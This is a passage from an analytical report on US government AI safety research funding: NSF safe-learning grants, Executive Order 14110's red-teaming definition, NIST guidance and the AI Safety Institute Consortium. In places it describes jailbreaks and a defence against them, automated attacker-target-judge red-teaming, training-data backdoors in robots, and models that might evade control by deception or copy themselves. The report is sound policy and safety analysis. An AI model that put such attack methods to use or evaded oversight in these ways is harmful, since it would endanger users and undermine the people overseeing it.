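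The complete list should be in the NSF's database, which covers awards since 1989. NSF's *Award Search Overview* explains how to search it by keyword, program and date. When universities share a project, its title begins "Collaborative Research: SLES:", so a search for titles that begin with "SLES:" will miss it. The NSF also gives each university its own record. Nebraska and Augusta, for example, hold awards 2331937 and 2331938 for a single project, so counting titles instead of records avoids counting a project twice.

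Abstracts are also less informative than they look. The abstract in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, for the Georgia Tech project, criticizes evaluating traditional systems "pointwise with respect to a fixed test set". That sentence comes from the NSF's call, except that the investigators changed "high-stakes" environments to "complex" ones. They also took the project's overall goal from the call almost word for word. Their own contribution to the abstract is mainly a list of tools (control theory, multi-agent autonomy and formal methods) and the idea of combining model-based and model-free learning. A model-based controller calculates its actions from a description of how the machine moves, while a model-free one learns them by trial and error.

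Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025) described the project more specifically to other grant holders in *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*. They planned a monitor for unsafe behaviour and a learning method that settles on an answer within a time fixed in advance. The time limit matters for a vehicle because a controller without one may learn to recover from a skid too late.

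### Cars and robots

The University of Virginia's project, called CRASH, looks for traffic situations that make a self-driving car fail. Amar Kulkarni, Shangtong Zhang and Madhur Behl published a first version in 2024. In a simulator, they used reinforcement learning to train other cars to cause collisions with the self-driving car. They then used the crashes to retrain the self-driving car's planning software, which they called safety hardening.

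On a simple two-lane highway, cars trained to cause collisions did so in more than 90% of runs, and hardening the planner reduced the collision rate by 26%. If the planner started near 90%, it would still have crashed in about two runs out of three. Few real drivers try to hit anyone, so these rates overstate the danger in ordinary traffic. The researchers called the results preliminary, and the experiment is better evidence that their method finds failures than that it fixes them.

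Tianyi Zhang's second-round project at Purdue, listed by CPS-VO as *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*, has a similar aim to CRASH but a different method. Whitebox testing uses access to the software's internals, which CRASH doesn't need. A self-driving car typically has separate modules for seeing, predicting what others will do, and planning. Engineers can use whitebox testing to find which module caused a near-collision and repair it.

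The Illinois and South Carolina team wanted to prevent failures while a machine was running. *DeSimplex* (Hovakimyan, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a system that hands control from a learned component to a "high-assurance" one whenever the machine is about to cross a safety boundary. The name refers to Simplex, a design that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. The taxiing aircraft from the Assured Autonomy program used the same idea.

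The team also used the term "guaranteed tubes". A tube is the region around a planned path that a machine provably won't leave. If engineers can prove that a drone stays within 0.5 metres of its path in a given wind, the planner only has to keep the path more than 0.5 metres from every wall. A stronger wind widens the tube, but a drone that learns a better model of the wind can narrow it and fly through smaller gaps. Naira Hovakimyan's team also wanted the learned part to adapt to unexpected changes, which could help with DARPA's objection that the fallback takes over too often for the machine to do its job. According to Tucker, who wrote about the project for the University of Illinois, its possible uses include space exploration, health care and power infrastructure.

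Nikolai Matni and George Pappas's project at Penn, with a partner at Berkeley, defined "end-to-end" safety as safety over a system's whole life, including design and use. Matni told Mallon that others may use the term to mean a guarantee on the full system.

Designers prepare the machine for "known unknowns" by randomising the training environments or by looking for the worst conditions they expect. During use, the machine also meets "unknown unknowns". A monitor has to detect that the situation is outside the training data, and the machine then has to balance staying safe against learning more about the situation. Designers use the new data to build the next version. Matni planned to test this with a four-legged robot on a search-and-rescue task in unpredictable terrain and weather.

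GRASP Lab's *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* promised systems that are "provably robust and resilient" only to known unknowns, with automated monitoring for unknown unknowns. Matni hoped to collect enough data on them eventually. "I'm okay with losing a few robots," he said, which is a sensible attitude to laboratory robots but could not be used to certify an airliner.

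Matni also wanted a theory of which data are "safety rich". A robot learns very little about slipping from an hour of walking on flat ground, but a lot from one slip on an oily patch. In 2024 Bruce Lee, Ingvar Ziemann, Pappas and Matni published an algorithm for choosing informative experiments. It estimates how the machine moves, works out which remaining uncertainties matter most for controlling it, and designs experiments to reduce them. If balance depends heavily on the floor's grip and barely on the battery's weight, the robot should do its trials on slippery floors.

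They proved how quickly control improves as the number of experiments grows, for a broad class of machines that earlier theory didn't cover. In simulations, their method beat experiments not aimed at the control task. But they measured how far the machine fell short of the best possible performance, not accidents, and a theory of safety-rich data would need a measure of harm.

### Noticing the unfamiliar

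The Wisconsin project aims to make models detect inputs unlike those they were trained on. *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025) illustrates the problem with a road scene from a clip in which a Tesla nearly runs into a train. In the example, a model trained on driving data labels the unknown object a billboard with 95% confidence and predicts that it is safe to drive on.

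A classifier can be this confident because it only compares the labels it knows with each other. The network gives each label a raw score, s, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a picture of a car scores 10 for "car", 7 for "pedestrian" and 6 for "billboard", while the train scores 3 for "billboard", 0 for "car" and −1 for "pedestrian". The formula gives the top label about 94% in both cases, because the gaps between the scores are the same. But the train's scores are all much lower, which suggests that none of the labels fits.

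Sharon Li and colleagues had proposed a fix in 2020, before the grant. Their method adds up the same exponentials and takes the logarithm, which gives 10.07 for the car and 3.07 for the train. A system with a threshold of 6 would accept the car picture and reject the train picture.

Examples of strange objects make it easier to choose the threshold and train a good detector, but nobody can list all such objects in advance. The project's approach was to learn from the data a system receives after people start using it. In 2024 Xuefeng Du, Li and two colleagues published a method for doing this with unlabelled pictures, most of them ordinary and a few strange. For each picture, the method calculates how the network's weights would change if it trained on its own prediction. Strange pictures tend to produce changes that differ noticeably from those produced by the training data. The method sets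 aside the pictures that are probably strange and trains a separate detector on them.

The researchers proved limits on the sorting step's error rate under stated conditions. The detector still depends on past examples of strange objects that resemble the ones it will face later. If no car in the fleet has ever encountered a train, the guarantee gives little assurance about how the detector will handle the first one.

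Li's group also moved towards language models. The project's presentation covers driving and then models that take both images and text, and in 2024 Du, Li and Chaowei Xiao published a related method for detecting answers that a language model has made up. It searches the model's internal activity, across many unlabelled answers, for a pattern that separates the probably false ones. Counting the Wisconsin project only under uncertainty therefore slightly understates how much the program dealt with language models.

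### Proofs for smaller networks

Nebraska and Augusta had the most traditional verification project. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* defines system-level safety as meeting safety requirements to protect the system from "accidental failures", such as hitting a cyclist. A qualitative assessment gives a yes-or-no answer to whether the system meets a requirement, and a quantitative one gives a number for how safe it is.

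Hoang-Dung Tran, who led the project at Nebraska, had worked on verification tools at Vanderbilt with Assured Autonomy funding. These tools calculate a network's reachable set, which is every output it could produce from a given range of inputs. This gets harder as the network grows.

*Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* (Xiang, 2025) reported two ways around this. One was to replace a single network of 200 hidden neurons with several networks of 20, each handling part of the task, with rules for switching between them. Weiming Xiang's team at Augusta trained both versions to reproduce human handwriting motions. The small networks gave tighter reachable sets and took much less computing time. Xiang's figures for five shapes range from 0.08% to 3.6%, apparently of the single network's time. The team also got the best accuracy in its comparison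 on data from a six-joint industrial robot.

Handwriting is a long way from traffic, and the method works best when a task splits neatly into parts. The other idea is easier to apply to existing systems. Engineers often compress a network so that it fits on a small computer, by removing connections or storing the weights less precisely. Any proof about the original network then no longer covers the one in the machine. Xiang's team calculates the largest possible difference between the two:

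$$\rho = \max_{x \in X} \lVert f_1(x) - f_2(x) \rVert$$

Here f₁ is the original network, f₂ is the compressed one and X is the whole range of inputs.

The lane-keeping car shows how this can be used. The car was proven to stay within 0.825 metres of the centre of the lane, and a wheel touched the line at 0.9 metres. Each extra metre of error in the network's estimate added 1.5 metres to the 0.825-metre bound. The proof therefore still holds for the compressed network if 0.825 + 1.5ρ < 0.9, so ρ must be below 0.05 metres. If the difference is larger, the engineers can retrain the small network to bring it closer to the original. Xiang's team tried this on eight compression methods and two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs. These classifiers are far smaller than a modern language model.

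Penn's other project used a weaker kind of guarantee. Its title includes the word "conformal", which refers to conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to set a margin for future ones. Suppose a camera has estimated the distance to 99 pedestrians, and an engineer sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th is 0.8 metres, the next error has at least a 95% chance of being 0.8 metres or less. A robot using the camera can then treat every pedestrian as 0.8 metres closer than estimated.

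This works for networks of any size because it doesn't require looking inside them. But the next pedestrian has to come from the same conditions as the first 99. If the engineer collected them all in daylight, the 95% guarantee doesn't apply at night. *Science of Safe AI*, the 2025 workshop report, describes statistical methods generally as "brittle" under distribution shift. The investigators planned to combine this approach with formal specifications and reinforcement learning.

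### Language models

Harvard's project, "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term", sounds the most like AI safety as the AI safety community understood it. According to NSF, the researchers would develop ways of deploying systems like ChatGPT with "solid theoretical assurances" that the systems will not stray from their intended behaviour. This is very ambitious, because it requires defining a chatbot's intended behaviour.

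Researchers at UCLA and Illinois studied the related problem of checking a model that writes one word at a time. Checking every possible answer is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of just 20 words. Researchers can instead prove something about how the model chooses each next word, or block bad words as it writes. The NSF expected the work to reduce unexpected failures, prevent bias and align AI systems "with human values and societal norms". A program can check whether a medical chatbot ever recommends more than a fixed dose, but nobody has a comparable test for societal norms.

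Cho-Jui Hsieh of UCLA, who attended the program's 2025 workshop, published a more practical method in 2024 with Yihan Wang, Zhouxing Shi and Andrew Bai. It defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals. The defence lets the model answer, then asks a language model to guess what question would have produced that answer. If an attacker hides a request for bomb instructions inside a story about a grandmother, the answer still contains the instructions, so the guessed question tends to be a direct request for them. If the model refuses the guessed question, the defence refuses the original prompt.

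The method did well in the researchers' tests but comes without a guarantee. It also defends against adversaries, which the NSF had excluded from this program. The safety grant's share of the funding is unclear, because professors often support one paper with several grants. Still, a language model that behaves well only when nobody is trying to mislead it would not reassure many people, and it is hard to see how researchers could have studied chatbot safety for three years without running into jailbreaks.

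### The workshop at Penn

The program's investigators met on 26 February 2025 at the invitation-only workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania. The workshop was also the program's official meeting of grant holders. According to the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the aim was to use ideas from the AI and machine-learning community "to broaden the scope of SLES".

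The workshop needed outsiders for that because most grant holders had backgrounds in engineering or verification (seven of the eleven first-round awards fall in the first two groups of the table). Alur therefore also invited researchers in machine-learning theory and natural language processing.

One working group tried to define safety and ended up with three kinds:

- **Safety with respect to the system's state** means that the machine stays out of bad situations. A drone doesn't hit the ceiling, for example, and a car never exceeds the speed limit.
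- **Safety with respect to adversaries** means that the system withstands deliberate changes to its inputs, or a specified kind of attack.
- **Safety with respect to people** means that people can understand the system and its limits. The group thought that a model which gives a correct answer for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe.

The NSF's call covered the first kind thoroughly and excluded most of the second. The exclusion probably never made much sense to the verification researchers, because their proofs, as in the lane-keeping example, hold whether or not there is an attacker.

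Another working group dealt only with attacks and defences, particularly for language models and AI agents. It covered jailbreaks, corrupted training data and the theft of models or private data. The group thought researchers had paid too little attention to systems that use tools or control robots. For example, an attacker could plant a backdoor in a robot through its training data, and there were few good tests for this. The group also noted that learning how a model works internally helps attackers as well as defenders, since an attacker who knows which part produces refusals knows what to disable.

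Some participants worried that a system built around exaggerated worst cases would be "overly cautious and consequently could be less safe". For example, a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag may get hit from behind.

So within two years of the call that left adversaries out, people were discussing them again as part of the subject. The discussion gave researchers a good argument for defending robots against corrupted training data, but it did not decide funding, and by then the NSF program had no open deadline for proposals.

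### What happened to the program

The NSF's web page now lists the program as archived. The NSF had budgeted for only the two rounds, which suggests that the program ended when the planned money ran out rather than being cancelled. I have not checked whether the NSF later opened a direct successor under another name.

NSF award 2612141 appears to be the Nebraska and Augusta project under a new number rather than a renewal, though the match is unconfirmed. GrantEngine, a commercial grant-search site, lists the award, which the NSF and Open Philanthropy funded with up to $400,000 until July 2027. The investigators plan to test their methods on F1Tenth cars, small self-driving race cars, which suggests it is the same project. NSF award numbers usually begin with the fiscal year, so this one looks like a new grant from 2026, but the NSF can also issue a new number when a researcher moves to another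 university and takes the grant along.

The government may have cut some of the program's grants after January 2025, but this is also unchecked. It is worth checking because both language-model projects were at universities in conflict with the Trump administration. The NSF terminated Harvard's grants in bulk in May 2025, and a federal judge ruled in September that the cuts to the university's research funding were illegal. The NSF suspended about 300 grants at UCLA at the end of July, and in August another judge ordered it to restore them. UCLA's partner, Illinois, probably had its own award for its share of the work, which a suspension at UCLA would not have stopped. The end dates in the NSF's database should show whether either project finished early.

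## What did the 2023 executive order mean by red-teaming, and did grant calls take up the word?

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions about AI. It defined "AI red-teaming" so broadly that the term covered much of what robustness researchers already did. The order required companies building the largest models to tell the government how those models performed in red-teaming tests, but it gave universities no money for red-teaming. In 2025, the year President Trump revoked the order, DARPA made the clearest use of the word in a call for research, for SABER, its program to test military AI by attacking it.

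### What the definition covered

The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" that looks for weaknesses in an AI system. The testers often work alongside the system's developers and under controlled conditions. Dedicated teams usually do this testing, using "adversarial methods" to look for problems such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations, or ways to misuse the system.

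"Often" and "most often" mean that none of those details is compulsory. Any organised search for flaws in an AI system qualifies.

In computer security, red-teaming means imitating a real adversary's attack, which is narrower than the order's definition. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that the order's definition was "clearly not limited to security" and did not require adversarial attacks.

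| Test | Red-teaming in the security sense? | Under the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers break into a bank's network with its permission | Yes | Only if they are testing an AI system |
| Testers trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice | Debatable | Yes |
| An auditor checks whether a hiring model marks down women | No | Yes |
| Researchers look for stickers that make a car misread a sign | Yes, if they imitate a real attacker | Yes |
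| Engineers simulate fog to see when a camera-guided aircraft loses the centreline | No | Yes |

The order put fog and stickers, which the NSF's safety call had kept apart, under one name.

### How war games led to chatbots

The term "red-teaming" comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. American planners in the Cold War called that side red, and people in computer security later borrowed the idea. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI without a military or cybersecurity background knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever held.

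By then some AI companies had already changed the purpose of the attack. In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid people to try to get chatbots to say harmful things, and published nearly 39,000 of their attempts. A tester succeeded by getting an offensive or dangerous answer from the model, not by breaking into a computer.

This kind of testing has a lot in common with the search for the most damaging change to an image, which is the inner maximum in adversarial training. Someone red-teaming a chatbot looks for the prompt p that leads to the most harmful answer:

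$$\max_{p\in P} J\big(f(p)\big)$$

Here f(p) is the chatbot's answer, P is the set of everything the tester might type, and J is a judge's score for how harmful the answer is. The image and chatbot problems are both searches for the worst case, but only the image problem has a correct label and a limit on the attacker. The chatbot result therefore depends on who or what does the judging.

Software can do this search too. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the standards agency NIST, describes automated red-teaming with an attacker model, a target model and a judge. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers and the judge scores the answer. The score serves as a reward for training the attacker to write better prompts. This requires only black-box access to the target. Other attacks use the network's gradients, as attacks on images do.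 Prompts found on an openly available model often work on closed ones.

A group that had spent years attacking image classifiers could therefore apply many of the same methods to chatbots and call the new work red-teaming rather than adversarial robustness.

### What the order required, and of whom

Companies had to report on "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of its three examples was a model that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", a worry that came from AI safety.

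Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A computing cluster at the order's other reporting threshold, 10²⁰ operations per second, would need about 12 days at full speed to do that much work. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 had taken about a fifth as many operations, and no university had come close to the threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

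The order told companies to report the results of tests based on NIST's guidance. Before that guidance existed, they had to report any red-teaming they had done on four subjects:

- whether the model made it easier for people outside governments to develop biological weapons
- whether it could find and exploit software flaws
- whether it could use software or tools to influence events
- whether it could copy or spread itself

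Discriminatory outputs, which the definition names, are not on this list.

NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and to help provide testbeds. The NSF's only part in the red-teaming instructions was to help with the testbeds. Its main tasks were elsewhere in the order:

- By 28 January 2024, start a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computers, data and models.
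- By 27 February 2024, fund a network of researchers working on privacy-enhancing technologies.
- By 28 March 2024, fund at least one regional innovation program that gives priority to AI.
- By 22 April 2025, establish at least four new National AI Research Institutes, in addition to the 25 that existed.

The NSF started the computing pilot four days early. Some of these tasks, especially the institutes, brought universities money. Earlier institutes had typically received up to $20 million each over five years, so four more might cost about $80 million, four times the planned budget of the safety program. But the order did not say that any of them should study robustness or red-teaming.

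A president cannot create research funding by executive order, because Congress sets the NSF's budget. Biden could tell the agency what to prioritize with the money it already had. A robustness researcher who wanted to red-team language models still had to find an existing program and write a proposal that fit its call.

### What NIST wrote

NIST published its main response to the order, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order. It is a companion to an earlier framework and gives advice on generative AI. It lists 12 risks, including false answers, bias and help with weapons, and suggests ways to manage them. Following it is voluntary.

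The document calls red-teaming "an evolving practice" and describes four kinds. Members of the public can try a system and report what goes wrong, which works better with large groups. Experts in a field such as medicine can find problems the public would miss. The two groups can also work together, for example with experts checking or rewriting the public's prompts. Finally, people can work with an AI system that generates attacks, which may cost less. NIST adds that the results depend on the testers' backgrounds and need further analysis before anyone bases decisions on them.

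That is reasonable advice for a company choosing testers, but it is less useful to a scientist because it doesn't specify how many attempts are enough or how to compare two exercises. NIST also left out "speculative risks" that might come with more advanced systems. The order had asked companies about models that copy themselves, while the main guidance dealt with risks for which there was already evidence.

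Tech Policy Press (2024) reports that NIST released two more products the same day. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, issued draft guidance on generative AI and dual-use models. NIST also released Dioptra, a testing platform that measures how much particular attacks reduce a system's performance. GARD's testbed, Armory, had done something similar since 2021.

NIST's guide to adversarial machine learning came from a separate project. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues from NIST, Northeastern University and the company Robust Intelligence published the first edition in January 2024. The 2025 edition added one author from the US AI Safety Institute and one from its British counterpart. The guide covers attacks such as altered images, poisoned training data and jailbreaks, but explicitly leaves out flaws that cause failures without an attacker.

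Its glossary nevertheless takes the definition of red teaming from Biden's order, which covers failures of both kinds. NIST shortened the wording and dropped "harmful or discriminatory outputs". That omission fits the views of the Trump administration, which had taken office two months earlier and opposed much federal work on bias. But NIST also dropped the references to a controlled environment and collaboration with developers, which nobody had a political reason to remove, so it may just have wanted a shorter entry.

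### Where the word appeared in calls and awards

DARPA took up the word "red-teaming" most clearly, in its 2025 announcement of SABER. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the program, uses the older military meaning and applies it to machine-learned components. That meaning draws little from the executive order, which had left military uses of AI to a separate memorandum.

The word "red-teaming" also changed what counted as a contribution from universities. The NSF's 2017 cybersecurity call and GARD had both steered researchers away from inventing attacks, whereas SABER called for new ones. Researchers who are good at breaking models have a much better chance of funding under a red-teaming call than under a call for defences.

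The NSF's vocabulary changed less visibly. Its cybersecurity program had added the security of generative AI as a topic, which would cover the red-teaming of chatbots under another name. The investigators who received the safety program's first awards had written their proposals months before the order, so they could not have been responding to it. Some of their work still fits the order's definition of red-teaming, such as the University of Virginia's search for traffic situations that make a self-driving car crash.

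It is unknown how far the word spread among grant holders, as no published count of NSF award abstracts that mention red-teaming has turned up. A raw total from the NSF's award database would be misleading because "red team" also appears in ordinary cybersecurity projects and shared projects are counted more than once. The total would also rise as research on language models grew, even if the share of abstracts using the word barely changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4 of 50 abstracts on language models mentioned red-teaming in 2022, and 40 of 400 did in 2025. The total would be ten times higher, but the share would have risen only from 8% to 10%.

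A better test would compare abstracts from before and after the word appeared in a particular call. Grant holders do copy their funder's language, as the Georgia Tech team did in its abstract.

### Whether the term was too loose

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed recent industry red-teaming exercises and the research literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They concluded that red-teaming was useful as a "big-tent idea" for many ways of reducing harm, and that companies might do it well in private. But they thought officials and companies who publicly presented it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", measures that look protective but do little to protect. Basic questions were still open, including what red-teaming meant and what regulators could use it for.

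Arithmetic shows why a bare red-team result is hard to interpret. Suppose each attempt to get a dangerous answer from a chatbot has a 1% chance of working, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{\,n}$$

which is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and more than 99% for 500. A company that stops after 10 attempts will probably report that it found nothing, and a company that makes 500 will almost certainly report a failure, even if their models are equally safe. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which makes a short test look even better than it should. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may miss weaknesses open to people with "more time, resourcing, or luck".

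Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions for anyone planning a red-teaming exercise, including what the team is testing, who its members are, what resources it has and how it will report the results. A good grant proposal already answers most of these, but the order's definition didn't require anyone to answer them.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* instead criticizes the practice as too narrow, because most teams look for technical weaknesses in a single model, whereas red-teaming in the military and in cybersecurity meant questioning a whole plan. Both criticisms can be true, because when a word is vague enough to cover almost anything, people will mostly do the part that is easiest to automate.

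The loose definition may also affect researchers' legal position. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking law against people who test security in good faith. It is unclear whether that policy covers a professor who probes a chatbot for racial bias. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that legal protections might have to change along with the definition. In October 2024 the government turned down a request to exempt research on biased and harmful AI outputs from the copyright law against bypassing digital locks.

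Microsoft's red team gave the most detailed reply to the sceptics in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" and drew on the team's own experience. The team begins each operation by describing the system, the attacker, the weakness and the possible damage, which answers part of the complaint about vagueness. It also argues that red-teaming differs from running a safety benchmark because testers imitate real attacks on a whole product. One of the paper's eight lessons is that attackers don't need to compute gradients to break an AI system, since simpler tricks often work. Much university research on robustness had concentrated on those gradient calculations.

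The reply is persuasive about what an experienced team can do, but it does less to answer Feffer and colleagues. They had accepted that companies might do good work in private, and doubted the value of public claims about that work. Outsiders still can't tell from a phrase such as "we red-teamed the model" whether anyone tried 10 prompts or 10,000.

The critics have the better case on research funding. A definition that covers hiring audits, fog simulations and jailbreaks gives a reviewer no way to rank them. A program can fix that by specifying the attacker and how success is measured. Bastian did so for SABER, though his formula has its own problems.

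### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to review everything the government had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy.

The reporting duty ended with the order. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter, including their red-team results, but it never finalized it.

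Most of the NSF's tasks had a legal basis outside the order. Congress had authorized AI research institutes in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which is still in force. The order's deadline for the four new institutes fell three months after the revocation, so nobody could enforce it, but the NSF continued the program and announced more institutes that July. The computing pilot also continued.

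NIST's guidance survived the order's revocation because it had never been binding. NIST still publishes the generative AI document, which its website credits to Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), and last updated the web page in April 2026. In its AI plan of July 2025, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the underlying framework. The adversarial machine-learning guide continued to cite the revoked order for its definition of red teaming.

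In June 2026, Trump signed an order on AI and security that brought back government testing of the most capable models in a weaker form. The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order* reports that it sets a voluntary review period within 30 days of a model's public release, down from 90 in a draft that Trump scrapped in May. Companies can decline this review, whereas Biden's order required those above the threshold to hand over their red-team results. Trump had said the draft "could have been a blocker" to innovation, according to CIO Dive. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the signed order as part of an effort to lead the world in AI and cybersecurity.

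## What did universities gain by joining the NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium?

Universities that joined the consortium could take part in the government's discussions about how to test AI, and they gained a credential with "AI Safety" in its name, but they got no research money. NIST, the federal standards agency, started the consortium alongside the US AI Safety Institute. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, announced the institute on 1 November 2023 at Britain's AI Safety Summit, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. The institute's job was to develop tests and guidelines for AI, according to NIST (2024), and NIST (2023) described the consortium as "a core element" of the institute.

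### How a university joined

NIST invited companies, universities, non-profits and government bodies to send letters of interest. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) asked applicants what role they would play, what expertise they would bring, and which products, data or other capabilities they would use. NIST expected members to contribute in at least one of 17 listed areas of expertise. A robustness group could offer expertise in AI safety, red teaming or testing methods, and a business school could offer economic analysis.

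NIST promised to choose from the complete letters on a first come, first served basis. The notice does not mention peer review, so membership is not evidence that NIST had judged a university's research to be good. Applying was also easy. NIST estimates that the current online form takes about five minutes to fill in, whereas the NSF's safety program gave applicants 15 pages to describe a project.

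NIST received more than 600 letters of interest in 75 days, and the consortium had more than 200 members when Raimondo announced its launch on 8 February 2024. Membership later passed 280, so fewer than half of the letters led to membership. It is unclear how many applicants NIST turned down and how many lost interest or could not agree to the terms.

### What the agreement did and did not provide

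Members signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a kind of contract Congress created in the 1980s so that federal laboratories could work with outsiders. Under that law, a laboratory can share its staff, equipment and facilities with a partner but cannot give the partner money, so membership could not work like a grant. The notice doesn't mention a membership fee, though the law would have allowed NIST to charge one.

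Under the notice, members were to provide the consortium with expertise, models, data, support for its projects, or space for workshops. If a professor spent a day a month on a working group, the university or one of the professor's other funders, rather than NIST, paid for that time.

NIST funded some university research on testing AI separately from the consortium. In September 2024, for example, it awarded $6 million to Carnegie Mellon, a consortium member, for a center on AI measurement. The consortium's notice gave members no priority for such awards.

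Membership did not give universities early access to unreleased models. The institute arranged to test those models under separate agreements it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

Joining did not open the consortium to a university's whole faculty. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members must name every participant in the agreement, including people who help only informally or briefly. If a university joined through its business school, a robustness researcher in its computer science department could not take part without being named in the agreement.

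### Which universities joined

The first list of members (NIST, February 2024) has about 225 entries. About one in six, 38 in all, are universities, colleges or centers that belong to them. These represent 36 institutions, because Oklahoma and Buffalo each appear twice. Most of the other entries are companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but the list also includes AI safety non-profits such as Redwood Research and Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety.

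Many of the academic members were not robustness groups, and none of the 38 entries has the word "safety" in its name. American University joined through its business school, Duquesne through an ethics center, and Wichita State through its aviation research institute. Purdue joined through its Governance and Responsible AI Lab, but its NSF safety grant later went to Tianyi Zhang, who tests self-driving car software.

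Some universities with a record in robustness research joined the consortium, including Southern California, Maryland and Georgia Tech (through its research institute), which had all worked on GARD, DARPA's program on defending AI against deception. But of the 15 universities that had won the first NSF safety grants three months earlier, only Ohio State, Princeton and South Carolina were members at first.

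### How universities presented their membership

The University of Southern California (USC) announced that it had joined an initiative for "trustworthy and safe AI". The announcement, Blumenthal's *USC Viterbi Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium*, cited the university's rank in federal computing funding and the decades of AI work at its Information Sciences Institute as credentials. USC had earlier worked on defences against deception under GARD, so it appeared under two labels within a few years, although the announcement doesn't show that any laboratory there had changed its research.

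USC's announcement took some of its wording from NIST, including the description of the participants as "AI creators and users, academics, government and industry researchers, and civil society organizations".

The Information and Intelligence Group, which NIST lists under the University of Illinois, also borrowed NIST's wording. NIST's launch announcement, NIST (2024), includes the aim of "developing interoperable and effective tools for safety around the world". The group's version, which Newswise carried, is "setting interoperable and effective safety around the world". It omits the word "tools" and no longer quite makes sense.

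Press officers usually write these announcements, so they are better evidence of how a university wanted to look than of what its researchers thought. They still show that universities would repeat an agency's safety language when no grant depended on it. By contrast, the Georgia Tech investigators, whose abstract copied the NSF's phrases, had money at stake.

A member could also mention the consortium in a grant proposal, most naturally in the broader impacts section of an NSF proposal, as evidence that a standards agency might use the results. How often researchers did this, and whether reviewers cared, is unknown.

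### What the working groups produced

NIST first divided the members into five working groups, on risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. The red-teaming group was the obvious place for people who had spent years attacking image classifiers. Its subject came from the notice, where NIST had said the consortium would develop "guidance, methods, skills and practices for successful red-teaming".

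There is little public evidence of what the groups achieved. NIST promised in its 2023 notice that the work would be "open and transparent". But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in 2026 that the agency had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST now says it will give members the full list of activities, with their goals and outcomes.

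The consortium's records are private, so NIST's staff may have used members' advice in a guideline without crediting them. But NIST's best-known product of the period, its July 2024 guidance on generative AI, credits a public working group that NIST had opened to volunteers months before the consortium existed. A university could try to influence that document without joining the consortium.

The consortium also seems to have become less active. By June 2025, when NIST last updated its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), the consortium was no longer accepting new letters of interest. In July 2026 NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August, and it has described its group on chemical and biological security as restarting.

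### How "safety" left the name

By April 2025, Trump's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to affect government scientists and their outside partners, according to Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*. In June, his new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is industry's main government contact for AI testing, evaluates American and adversary systems, and looks for national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to a hearing paper by the House Science Committee (2026).

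On 29 May 2026, NIST changed the consortium's name to the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, to focus it on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI systems. The change followed a recommendation in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Existing members had to sign an amendment but did not have to reapply.

NIST also changed how it described the members' past work on guidelines and standards. In 2024 it described this work as "laying the foundation for AI safety across the world". In a 2026 notice, it described the same work as "laying a foundation for global AI metrology" (NIST, 2026). Metrology is the science of measurement.

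The expertise that NIST wants from members shows the change most precisely. Between the 2023 notice and the application page of October 2026, the list shrank from 17 areas to 11:

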